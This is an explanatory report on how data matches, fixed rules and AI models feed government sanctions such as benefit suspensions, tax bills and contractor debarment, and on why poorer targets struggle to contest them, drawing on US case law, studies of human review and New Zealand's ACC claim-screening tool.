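# Unequal Power to Challenge AI-Supported Enforcement: Debarment, Benefit Fraud and Tax

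## How an automated finding becomes a sanction

Governments use computers to look for people and companies that may have claimed money they had no right to, underpaid their taxes or broken the terms of a contract. A tax office compares returns with the wages that employers report, a benefits agency checks claimants against lists of open arrest warrants, and a purchasing office screens suppliers before it pays them. An automated finding is the output of such a system when an institution uses it as a reason to act against a person or organisation, called the target. The action may be a stopped payment, a tax bill, a penalty or a bar on government contracts.

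Targets differ greatly in their ability to contest a finding. A large contractor can have its lawyers demand the file, hire a statistician to challenge the analysis and rely on income from other customers during the dispute. Someone on income support may receive the same kind of letter and have a week to answer, no lawyer and no savings. Contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, test them and get the decision changed, therefore depends on the target's means as well as the written rules. Officials, judges and scholars disagree about the remedy. Some want agencies to act quickly and hear objections afterwards, some want every target to have the means to test the finding, and some would make the institution responsible for finding its own errors.

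### Data matches, fixed rules and learned models

Many of the best-documented systems contain no artificial intelligence. The simplest is the data match. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, describes a matching programme as, generally, a computerised comparison of records from two or more automated systems. The memorandum concerns Do Not Pay, a US Treasury portal that agencies use to check benefit recipients, vendors and other payees against databases before paying them.

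A fixed rule applies a condition that a person wrote in advance, for example that every refund claim above a certain sum goes to an examiner. Developers train a learned model on past cases, and it scores new ones by the statistical patterns it found in them. Only a learned model produces an AI finding in the strict sense. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes machine-learning tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, that predict insider trading and flag investment advisers who are probably breaking the rules. It names the tax and environmental agencies among others building such tools.

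What a target has to test depends on which of these produced the finding. With a data match, the target can check whether the record is correct and belongs to the right person. With a fixed rule, the target can ask whether the rule fits the law. A learned model is harder to test. In *Contestability*, a set of lecture slides, the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that access to the source code is not enough, because one also needs the training data, which may contain other people's private information, and because even developers struggle to understand the output.

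Simple systems can also make mistakes. Bellovin gives the example of *Barry v. Lyon*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2016. Michigan had refused food and other assistance to Walter Barry and others because a database that used no AI wrongly listed them as having outstanding felony warrants. The court ruled that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

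### From data to appeal

The process begins with data often collected for another purpose, such as payroll records, bank balances or a warrant list. An error in that data carries through every later step. The target could prevent this by correcting the record, but must first know that it exists.

A flag then singles out a case for review or action. The target usually learns nothing at this point. Some flags will be false positives, raised when nothing was wrong.

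US law specifies what human review of data matches must involve. Under the Privacy Act of 1974 (current text on GovInfo), an agency may not stop, reduce or finally deny a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person a notice of its findings and allowed the reply period to expire. That period is 30 days unless the programme sets another. To verify a match, the agency must confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. For example, a claimant's name may be on her mother's savings account so that she can pay her mother's bills. An accurate match could then lead to the false conclusion that she hid savings, and only checking whether she had the use of the money would reveal the error.

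The statute has gaps. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of its senior officials, can waive verification for certain data on benefit payments if it has high confidence in their accuracy, and an agency can skip the waiting period if it sees a threat to public health or safety. According to a Congressional Research Service report on the Federation of American Scientists website, agencies have also interpreted the law's scope differently, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, attributed partly to unclear guidance.

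Agencies used to need a detailed written agreement before running a match through Do Not Pay. The Treasury has waived that requirement from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029 (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay*, 2025), and agencies now sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury instead. Agencies must still verify matches, because that duty is in a different subsection. But the old agreements had to explain how the agency would do this, and the public could ask for a copy. Whether outsiders can still find out how an agency checks its matches will depend on what the new agreements contain and who may read them.

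The notice letter is the target's first chance to challenge the finding, but it helps only if it gives reasons the target can understand and act on. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports the recommendations of a workshop of officials, technologists and advocates, lists opaque letters, trade-secret claims over how a system works, and unequal resources as obstacles to a challenge. Around this time, the institution may also impose an interim sanction, such as a stopped payment or a suspension, before anyone has decided the case. The target then has to reply while already under the penalty.

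In the reply, the target can dispute the facts, the identification or the criterion itself. For example, if the law grants a benefit based on medical necessity and the software scores five factors, the Lawfare recommendations would let the claimant rely on a sixth factor that bears on medical necessity, because the software's list has no legal force of its own. How far a reply can succeed depends largely on the case record and the burden of proof. The case record is the documents and data on which the decision rests, including the automated output and its inputs. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. An official who treats a flag as sufficient proof until the target disproves it has shifted that burden to the target without any change in the law.

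Then an official decides, and the target may appeal. The Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) describes in detail the American appeal process for disability benefits. A claimant could ask the state agency to reconsider, then go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, then to an appeals council and finally to a federal court. The hearing stage took 10 to 11 months, and the whole wait after benefits stopped was over a year. Each level within the administration reviewed the case afresh. The court had to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, so a claimant had to get factual errors corrected before reaching court.

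### Why a flag is not proof

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs 1,000,000 benefit claims through a detection system. Two per cent of the claims are fraudulent. The system catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers must then separate 16,000 fraudulent claims from 49,000 wrongly flagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
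| Honest claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All claims | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one in four of the 65,000 flags (16,000) is correct, because fraud is rare. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about 64% of the same system's flags would be correct. If fraud stayed at 2% but the system wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims instead of 5%, 62% would be correct.

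A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as almost 95% accurate, since it classifies 947,000 claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. The number that matters to a target is the share of flags that are right, and an agency can estimate it only by investigating flagged cases properly and with an open mind.

The flag is still useful. It raises the probability of fraud from 2% to about 25%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to stop somebody's rent money. The arithmetic is the same whether the flag came from a learned model, a fixed rule or a data match.

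### The legal baseline

American law on what a government must do before cutting off someone's benefits goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a Supreme Court case that involved no computers. Under New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments, a caseworker with doubts discussed them with the recipient, and a supervisor approved the termination. The recipient was then notified by letter and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file on paper. If that official agreed with the termination, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could have an in-person hearing only afterwards.

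The Court accepted the letter and, as a rule, the seven days' notice, but not the rule that kept recipients from speaking to the person deciding or questioning the witnesses against them. It held that before benefits are cut off, a welfare recipient must have timely notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original determination and bases the decision on the evidence at the hearing. The recipient may bring a lawyer, but the state need not provide one.

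The Court's reason was need. Ending aid during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to search for food and shelter then leaves that person less able to fight the decision. The Court contrasted this with the position of a "blacklisted government contractor". That contrast has shaped the law since, but it is crude, because a one-person firm whose only customer is a government department is closer to the welfare recipient than to an aerospace company.

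The majority acknowledged that its rule would cost money and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. Justice Black, dissenting, thought it absurd that a government should have to go on paying money "that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". His objection is still the main argument for acting before a hearing.

Six years later *Mathews* narrowed the reach of *Goldberg* and supplied the test that American courts still use. To decide what procedure the Constitution requires, a court weighs:

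- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra procedure would cost.

Eldridge, whose disability benefits had ended after a review of his medical file, lost on this test. The Supreme Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so a worker who loses them is probably in less need than a welfare recipient who loses welfare. It thought the risk of error modest, because the decisions relied mostly on written reports by doctors who had examined the claimant, and because the claimant's representative could see all the evidence before the cut-off. It also expected hearings for everyone to cost a substantial sum. It therefore held that a written exchange before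 the cut-off was enough, with a full hearing later. The Court kept to this view despite statistics on reversed decisions, which ranged from 3.3% of all terminations to 58.6% of those appealed.

For automated findings, the risk of error is the interesting factor. The Court said that it looks at the risk across the generality of cases, not at rare exceptions, and a detection system has a measurable error rate. An agency that acted on the flags in the invented example without further checks would be wrong three times in four, and a flag is much weaker evidence than a specialist's report on a patient. Careful review of each flag before a sanction may reduce the risk to a level that a court would accept. The test applies to the whole procedure, so the accuracy of the software alone does not settle the legal question.

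Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles every person to see their file and to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken. The article itself binds EU institutions, but the EU's Court of Justice has recognised the right to be heard as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they act within the scope of EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is narrower and covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it generally does not apply when a human has real involvement in the decision. The right to be heard applies whether or not a human is involved.

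### What makes a target weak

A right to reply helps some people more than others. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the law professor Marc Galanter, gives the standard explanation. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), call it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter sorted parties by how often they use the courts. Repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, handle many similar cases, have little at stake in any one and can plan for the long run. One-shotters, such as accident victims and people facing a criminal charge, rarely go to court. The stakes may be very large compared with what they own, or so small that pursuing the case costs more than it could bring in.

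Repeat players write the forms and build the record before any dispute starts. They keep specialists on hand, know the clerks, and can lose some cases without much harm. They also choose which cases to fight, and settle those that might set an unfavourable precedent. A government agency has nearly all of these advantages over nearly every target. A large contractor is also a repeat player, so it faces the agency on roughly equal terms.

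Galanter saw that dealing with the state often does not by itself put a party in a strong position to challenge it. Welfare clients and taxpayers deal with the state regularly, yet their resources allow them "at most a single crack at litigation". This report therefore distinguishes small targets from large ones by their money, legal help, experience of the procedure and ability to survive the sanction while contesting it.

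*Goldberg* itself gives a small example of the settling tactic, or at least of its effect. New York had cut off Juan DeJesus for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, and the Supreme Court noted that nothing in the record showed that anyone had resolved the factual dispute. Restoring payments to a claimant who sues can leave the practice in place for everyone else.

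Galanter's 1975 follow-up, *Afterword*, reported data from civil courts in three large American cities. Businesses and government bodies won complete victories in 65% of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals did so in 20% of the cases they brought against organisations. Organisations may bring stronger cases, although they also did better within almost every common category of case. Galanter admitted that no direct evidence linked the pattern to the advantages he had listed. The figures are old and concern ordinary lawsuits, so they support the claim that organisations have a general advantage, but they are weak evidence of its size in benefit or tax disputes today.

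When enforcement starts from an automated finding, the inequality lies mainly in access to records, the cost of expert help and the timing of sanctions.

*Goldberg* repeated an older principle that when the government's case depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the individual can show it to be untrue. An explanation gives the individual less than this. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high. She understands the refusal but has nothing with which to show that it was wrong. Of the 11 disputes examined there in which the person had no access to the evidence, only 1 ended well for that person, though this is a very small number of cases. For learned models, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), useful access would include the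 input values that the system held on the person, a way to try a limited number of alternative inputs, the chance to add missing information, and disclosure of whether equally good models would have disagreed about the case. The paper argues that European data protection law may already support claims to such access, which is a broad reading of Article 22.

Records are of little use to someone who cannot interpret them. A payslip may be enough to refute a bad data match, but challenging a machine-learning model may take a statistician. If the statistician charges 2,000 dollars and the agency is demanding 900, a rational target pays even if the finding is wrong. The agency spreads the cost of its own analysts over every case it handles.

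Timing can make the other two irrelevant. US agencies can also act against companies before a formal finding, by suspending them on suspicion, which temporarily bars them from government contracts, loans or grants. Debarment, a longer bar that usually lasts about three years, requires a formal finding. A firm with reserves and private customers may get through the wait. In *Mathews* the majority assumed that a disabled worker could usually manage as well, with savings, family earnings or other public help. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors after the benefits stopped, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

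## The case for acting first and hearing the target afterwards

Eldridge lost his case, and some officials and scholars would still defend the result. They think an institution with good grounds for suspicion should stop the payment or suspend the contractor straight away and hear objections afterwards. They accept that some of those affected will be innocent, but argue that an agency can pay an honest claimant the arrears later, whereas it usually can't recover money paid to a fraudster.

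### Recovery and protection

Supporters of acting first have long argued that wrongly paid benefits are hard to recover, and even the *Goldberg* majority conceded that they rarely are recovered. Organised fraud strengthens the argument, because someone who claims under a stolen identity can empty the account and disappear, leaving nothing for a hearing to recover.

How far this justifies stopping payments depends on how accurate the flags are. In the invented system, 16,000 of the 65,000 flags were right and 49,000 were wrong. Suppose that each claim pays 500 dollars a month and that the agency can recover nothing from fraudsters. Stopping every flagged claim for a month then keeps 8 million dollars from fraudsters and withholds 24.5 million from honest people, who get it back later. If a dollar of hardship counts the same as a dollar of public money, the pause does more good than harm only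 if each delayed dollar causes an honest claimant less than about 33 cents of harm, through late fees, borrowing or worse. If the agency could recover half of the fraudulent payments, the limit would fall to about 16 cents. If it could recover nothing but first checked the flags until nine in ten were right, the limit would rise to nine dollars, and the case for acting before a hearing would be very strong.

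A month's wait for a payment may do almost no harm to someone with savings, but someone behind with the rent may lose their flat. Stopping payments therefore often does the most harm to the people from whom an agency is least likely to recover money. A large contractor can survive the wait, but it also has assets that the government can pursue in court, so the difficulty of recovering money is a weaker reason to act first.

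Officials who suspend contractors also argue that suspension protects the public and does not punish anyone. Punishment requires proof that the target did something wrong, but a moderate risk may be enough to justify a protective measure. A purchasing office that suspects a supplier of forging safety certificates has good reason to stop ordering before anyone has proved the forgery. American rules on suspension and debarment rest on this distinction between protection and punishment, and the Small Business Administration has recently used suspension on a mass scale.

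The argument justifies acting on less evidence than a fine would need. It also limits what the agency may do, though its supporters mention this less often. An official who acts because of a risk has to lift the measure once the risk has gone, and should choose the mildest measure that deals with it. A one-person firm suspended for a year while nobody investigates will find it hard to tell the suspension from a punishment.

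### Fallible officials and existing law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that automated findings should be compared with existing decision-making, not with a careful official who has plenty of time, as critics sometimes imply. Coglianese and Lai's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) urges agencies to weigh the shortcomings of artificial intelligence against those of the existing process, which runs on "less-than-perfect human algorithms". Their longer article on which that essay draws, *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), frames the question as which of the two will work better. They do not endorse AI for every task, and in *Assessing Automated Administration* they advise administrators to ask whether the task meets the preconditions for using AI and whether the tool is likely to outperform the status quo. New Zealand government officials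 were blunter, calling automated tools for some benefit decisions a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026), whose headline says AI although its summary mentions only automated tools.

There is plenty of evidence of human error in both agencies and courts. At the Social Security Administration, which runs the disability programme that Eldridge relied on, some adjudicators grant benefits in 10% of their cases and others in 90%, as Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State*. When somebody sued for a debt does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the creditor without the defendant there to point out errors in the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 such cases in California. The auditors found defects that called for an amendment in 32% of the cases,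 inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum in 10%, and defects serious enough to rule out a judgment in 4%.

This evidence supports Coglianese's argument, but it weakens another reassurance from the same side, that a person always makes the final decision. If officials make many mistakes on their own, their approval of an automated result is weak evidence that the result is right.

Coglianese argues that agencies need no new legal doctrine to use AI, only evidence that it works. American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, he argues that an agency can meet this standard by validating its tool, which means showing that it performs as intended and achieves a justified objective. He adds that if a tool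 demonstrably outperforms an agency's officials, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. He has compared such tools to instruments. An official who penalises a food company for keeping its cold store too warm must show that the thermometer reads correctly, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese also expects AI to do well under the *Mathews* test, because it promises fewer errors and lower costs.

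Engstrom cites as precedent *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld a printed grid for deciding disability claims. The adjudicator took evidence on the claimant's disability and past work, then read the result off the grid. The grid was a fixed rule and did not involve AI, but it replaced a good deal of human judgment. The Court saw no breach of due process so long as the claimant could present individual information before the official applied the grid. Because of that condition, *Campbell* supports deciding by rule much more than it supports deciding first and hearing the claimant later.

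The comparison with a thermometer also has a weak point. Anyone can check a thermometer against another one, but checking a fraud score requires knowing which of the flagged people committed fraud. The agency learns that only from its own investigations, which the score may have influenced. A benefit claimant will probably never see the validation study.

Coglianese himself does not extend his support to general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They produce confident text, and a one-off policy question has no record of past answers to check it against. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. Its staff asked a language model which contracts of the Veterans Administration's health service did not directly support patient care, and treated those it listed as candidates for cancellation. The list apparently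 included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later admitted that the tool made mistakes and said that nobody should simply do what it recommended. The companies holding those contracts had neither done anything wrong nor been accused of it.

### Appeals and the price of procedure

Supporters of acting first also argue that if the agency was wrong, a reviewer will restore the money or lift the debarment on appeal. *Mathews* accepted this reasoning for disability benefits, and American law already applies something like it to the choice of whom to investigate. Engstrom explains that since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have treated enforcement choices as largely beyond review, partly because judges know less than agencies about how to spend a limited budget. Later cases also protected these choices from challenges by the targets themselves. A company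 that objects to being selected by an algorithm must usually wait for the enforcement action to end and then challenge the result.

Engstrom warns that more hearings and disclosure can drain energy from an already cautious government, and that well-off parties exploit such rights more readily than poor ones do. A rule that lets every contractor demand a hearing before suspension could mostly benefit the contractors with the largest legal departments. Galanter's work makes this very plausible. This is a good objection to rights that people need money to use, but it doesn't work well against duties the agency has whether or not anyone complains, such as verifying a data match before cutting a benefit.

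### Secrecy about selection

Agencies that select cases by computer often refuse to explain how, arguing that disclosure would help people evade detection. If a tax office announced that it examines every refund claim above 5,000 dollars, some cheats would claim 4,900. The argument is sound for a simple threshold, and also for a learned model when applicants can change the features it relies on. British officials have used it to withhold documents about detecting benefit fraud.

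The argument for secrecy covers less than agencies tend to claim. A claimant who asks what bank balance the agency holds under her name wants to correct a record, and a fraudster would learn little from his own record that he did not already know. Secrecy is also unnecessary for features the target cannot control. Karanicolas (2024) proposes a sensible test in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Agencies should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest in knowing. He also points out that the tension between secrecy and disclosure existed before AI.

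### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Officials' most common reassurance is that a human being decides. Karanicolas finds this unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. The experimental evidence does not fully support the suspicion of many critics that officials simply approve whatever the computer suggests.

In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child-protection workers real-time support from an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the predictions mechanically, and simulations suggested that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026),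 in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

Research on criminal justice has similar findings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another 2019 laboratory study, people who received recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The review reports that people often override algorithmic advice outside the laboratory, but this does not guarantee fairness. In a 2024 study of sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the advice, and black defendants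 tended to receive longer sentences.

For a target, the important question is whether a reviewer will correct a machine's error when that error is harsh. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested almost exactly this. Education experts reviewed identical pieces of student work, each with a score that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether its label attributed it to a person or to AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label. The work and the error were the same, so the label alone made the experts correct less.

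Better algorithms can also make the reviewer's job harder. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that untrained reviewers caught about 80% of an algorithm's false positives in one configuration. At the strictest threshold, which allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons, their detection rate fell by more than half compared with looser thresholds. Presumably the pairs that a strict algorithm still matches wrongly are also the pairs that look most alike to people. An agency that improves its fraud model might have the same problem, because the remaining false positives would be the honest people whose records look most like fraud.

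None of these experiments tested benefits officers reviewing fraud flags alongside many other files, so they don't show how often such officers would miss a mistake. They do suggest that how an institution organises the check matters a great deal. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers in a simulated court saw recommendations that cited the supporting passages and tables in the case file. Their accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they needed over 25% less time. With these citations, reviewers can check the evidence themselves instead of having to either trust a score or start the review again.

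### New Zealand's injury claims

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public injury insurer, pays weekly compensation to people who cannot work after an accident. In October 2025 it began testing a tool called HICO (Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes). According to internal documents reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026), the aim was to identify claims that clinical advisers could suspend quickly. HICO uses Anthropic's large language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, so its flags are AI findings in the strict sense. It reads medical notes, letters from health providers, scans and transcripts of case managers' phone check-ins with claimants. A flag concerns eligibility, usually whether the injury still explains why the person cannot work, and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

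The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received compensation for 70 to 365 days and had a recent scan and a current medical certificate. ACC instructed the model to sort each claim into "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". The first version flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and human checkers found that most of these were false positives. ACC changed the selection criteria and the prompts, and settled on a third version that flagged about half.

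So the human check worked at that stage, and ACC deserves credit for looking. The procedure for individual claims is less reassuring. A case manager had 72 hours to review each alert. Staff who referred a claim to a clinical adviser had to say why they thought the incapacity was unrelated to the covered injury, a question that assumes the conclusion. The adviser was asked, more neutrally, whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

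When staff picked claims by hand, advisers recommended suspension in about 15% of them. With HICO the share rose to 23.5%. Bradley describes the tool as much better than staff at finding cases, which is true if the advisers were right. But the share could also have risen because advisers were readier to recommend suspension when they knew the computer had picked the file. ACC could test these explanations by mixing flagged and unflagged files without telling advisers which were which. Its own risk review listed over-reliance by staff, wrong output from the model and unfair outcomes for Māori among the dangers. The trial data showed no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity, although some age groups were too small to be certain.

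The tool has been in full use since June 2026, and now screens people who have received compensation for 50 days or more. By late November staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims. (ACC's figure also appears once in Bradley's report as 2,177.) Over the same period a much larger number caused public concern, the count of letters telling clients that ACC had suspended an entitlement:

| Period | Suspension letters | Use of HICO |
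|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17,310 | None |
| 2024 | 26,305 | None |
| 2025 | 54,139 | Trial from October |
| January to October 2026 | 68,147 | Full use from June |

The tool cannot explain this rise. The number of letters doubled in 2025, when HICO was being trialled for at most three months. Even if all 2,117 flags had led to suspensions, they would amount to about 3% of the letters sent in the first ten months of 2026.

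*ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) quotes ACC's reply of 2 December from Michael Frampton, a deputy chief executive. Frampton denied that ACC was using the tool to cut costs. He said that ACC had always reviewed active claims and that HICO was "just a more efficient way" of choosing them, with people making every decision. Letters also go to clients who reach pension age and, more recently, to those whose medical certificate has expired, which would account for part of the increase. He added that ACC has more staff working one-to-one with injured people than ever, and that every client can ask for a review.

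According to Frampton, half of the flagged claims ended with no change. That is decent evidence that staff do not automatically act on flags, but it also means that at least half of the flags gave no grounds for suspension. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the entitlement, but Frampton could not say how many claims had each outcome. If the trial's rate of 23.5% carried over, about 500 people would have faced a recommendation to suspend, though nobody outside ACC can tell whether it did. Warren Forster, a lawyer and researcher who represents claimants, believes that thousands of people may not know of AI's role in their suspension. That looks too high for the period since June, when only about 1,060 flagged claims changed in any way.

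Frampton also compared the 2,100 flags with 105,000 new weekly compensation claims in a year, and ACC had earlier compared them with more than two million claims of all kinds. Neither total is the number the model screened, so neither shows how likely a person with a slow-healing sprain is to be flagged.

The most important number, how many of the suspensions were wrong, is missing. To estimate it, ACC would need to follow the people it suspended and count the decisions that reviewers overturned, separating claims that HICO had flagged from those it had not. NEWS WIRE's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bradley's reporting, gives figures for long-term compensation claims that ended for any reason. Of the 11,262 that ended in the 2025/26 year, 5,085 had no recorded reason. ACC also does not routinely track whether people work afterwards,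 so a fall in the number of claims could mean that people recovered or that they gave up.

ACC also refused to release the prompts, citing a need to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage". A claimant who knew them might choose words more carefully in a check-in call, so the evasion argument has some force there, but it has almost none for the scans. According to NEWS WIRE, ACC's privacy assessment justified the tool as a whole as a benefit to claimants, who may lose the job they had before the injury if they stay on compensation longer than they need to. But someone whose sprain hides an undiagnosed injury risks losing compensation too soon. Forster said that most of the clients he had represented after recent suspensions got the decision overturned with medical evidence. Even with a lawyer, this could take months.

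## The case for letting each target test the finding

Forster's clients overturned their suspensions with medical evidence, which a doctor can supply. People flagged by a fraud system often have no comparable evidence, because the evidence against them is a score or a database entry that the agency holds. Some scholars therefore want every target to have both the reasons for the finding and the means to check it.

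### Hearings without evidence

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined software that American states used to decide who qualified for public benefits. The software applied fixed rules and involved no AI, but programmers had changed some of the rules while turning them into code. Colorado's system prompted caseworkers to say whether homeless applicants for food stamps were beggars, which no federal or state policy required. It also violated federal and state law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

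A claimant had little chance of finding such an error. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so neither the claimant nor the hearing officer could see which rule had ended the benefit. Citron expected officers in that position to trust the computer. Courts disqualify an adjudicator for a personal or financial interest in a case, but not for trusting software too much. An expert who had read the code could correct the officer's impression, but under the *Mathews* test a court would probably refuse to require an expert because of the cost.

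Citron thought this calculation wrong for software. If an expert costs 30,000 dollars and the claimant is contesting 900, the testimony isn't worth its cost in that case alone. But if the expert finds a coding error that has cost 2,000 other people the same amount, the correction is worth 1.8 million dollars, and applying it to later cases costs almost nothing. A court that looks at one software case therefore counts the whole cost of the expert and a small fraction of the benefit. In ordinary hearings, the cost recurs. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended school pupils in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), it reasoned that schools would have to pay for the same procedure in every later suspension.

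Claimants rarely pay for this work, since the correction would mostly help strangers. Most of Citron's remedies therefore fall on the agency, which would keep audit trails, publish its source code, test the software on invented cases before launch, and train hearing officers to expect errors. Officers would also have to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer.

*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, argued again that missing audit trails make automated benefit decisions hard to challenge. In *Code and Consequences* (2026), a study of benefit-fraud algorithms, the law professor Michele Gilman calls hearings essentially useless while the system stays closed.

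### Building systems that people can challenge

In their 2024 Lawfare recommendations, Susan Landau, James Dempsey, Ece Kamar and Steven Bellovin set out 17 points for agencies that design or buy such systems. They begin with how a decision can go wrong. The training data may be inaccurate or biased, the software may misstate the law, the entry about one person may be false, or an official may misread an unclear output. A statistical model will also make some mistakes even when everything works as intended. An explanation of the output will not necessarily reveal any of these faults.

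Their most practical demand is reproducibility. When someone challenges a finding, the agency must be able to run the same inputs through the system and get the same output, so it must keep old versions and, for a learned model, its parameters. A claimant flagged by the first version of ACC's tool would learn little from testing the third version.

The recommendations also cover tools that only advise an official. If a lender's rule allows loans only to people with credit scores above 580, and the computer gives an applicant exactly 580, the loan officer who signs the refusal makes no real decision. Landau and colleagues would apply the same standards to simple systems and learned models, and they recommend that agencies consider not using a technique if people could not effectively challenge its results.

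They are less definite about money. They acknowledge that low-income people often cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that an appeal can take time away from work or caring for relatives. They recommend that agencies simplify and explain their procedures, which would help but would not cover the cost of a statistician.

### Five ways a challenge fails

Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (March 2026) sorts the obstacles by the point at which a challenge breaks down. Applied to a stopped benefit, they look like this:

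- **Opacity.** The letter gives no reason.
- **Explanation without evidence.** The letter blames undeclared income but does not identify the payment, so the claimant cannot check it.
- **Evidence without a forum.** The claimant has a payslip that refutes the finding, and no appeal body to show it to.
- **A forum without standards.** An appeal body exists, but nobody has said what a claimant must prove, and reviewers can decide as they like.
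- **Standards without remedies.** The agency admits the error and leaves the record uncorrected, so the next match flags the same person.

Laws that require explanations, including Europe's, mainly address opacity. Stewart focuses on the lack of evidence, which was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 legal disputes he collected. But he counted only disputes that reached a court or regulator. People who never learn why they lost a benefit may not sue, so opacity could be much more common than the 7% of cases in which he found it.

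The disputes date from 2012 to 2025 and come from 19 countries. They concern jobs, housing, credit, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart calls the systems algorithmic, a broader term than AI, and they include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. He counted a target as having full access if it obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or general patterns only. A target won if it obtained a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

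| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

In the 120 resolved cases, targets won 101 of the 109 in which they had some access and one of the 11 in which they had none. That one win came from California, where public anger and pressure from legislators made the unemployment agency reverse mass lockouts. The six losses with full access were all suits against online platforms, which American law shields from much liability for what their users post, so evidence could not help where the law barred the claim.

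Stewart also checked whether a good explanation could take the place of evidence. Among targets with access, about 94% won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four targets who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

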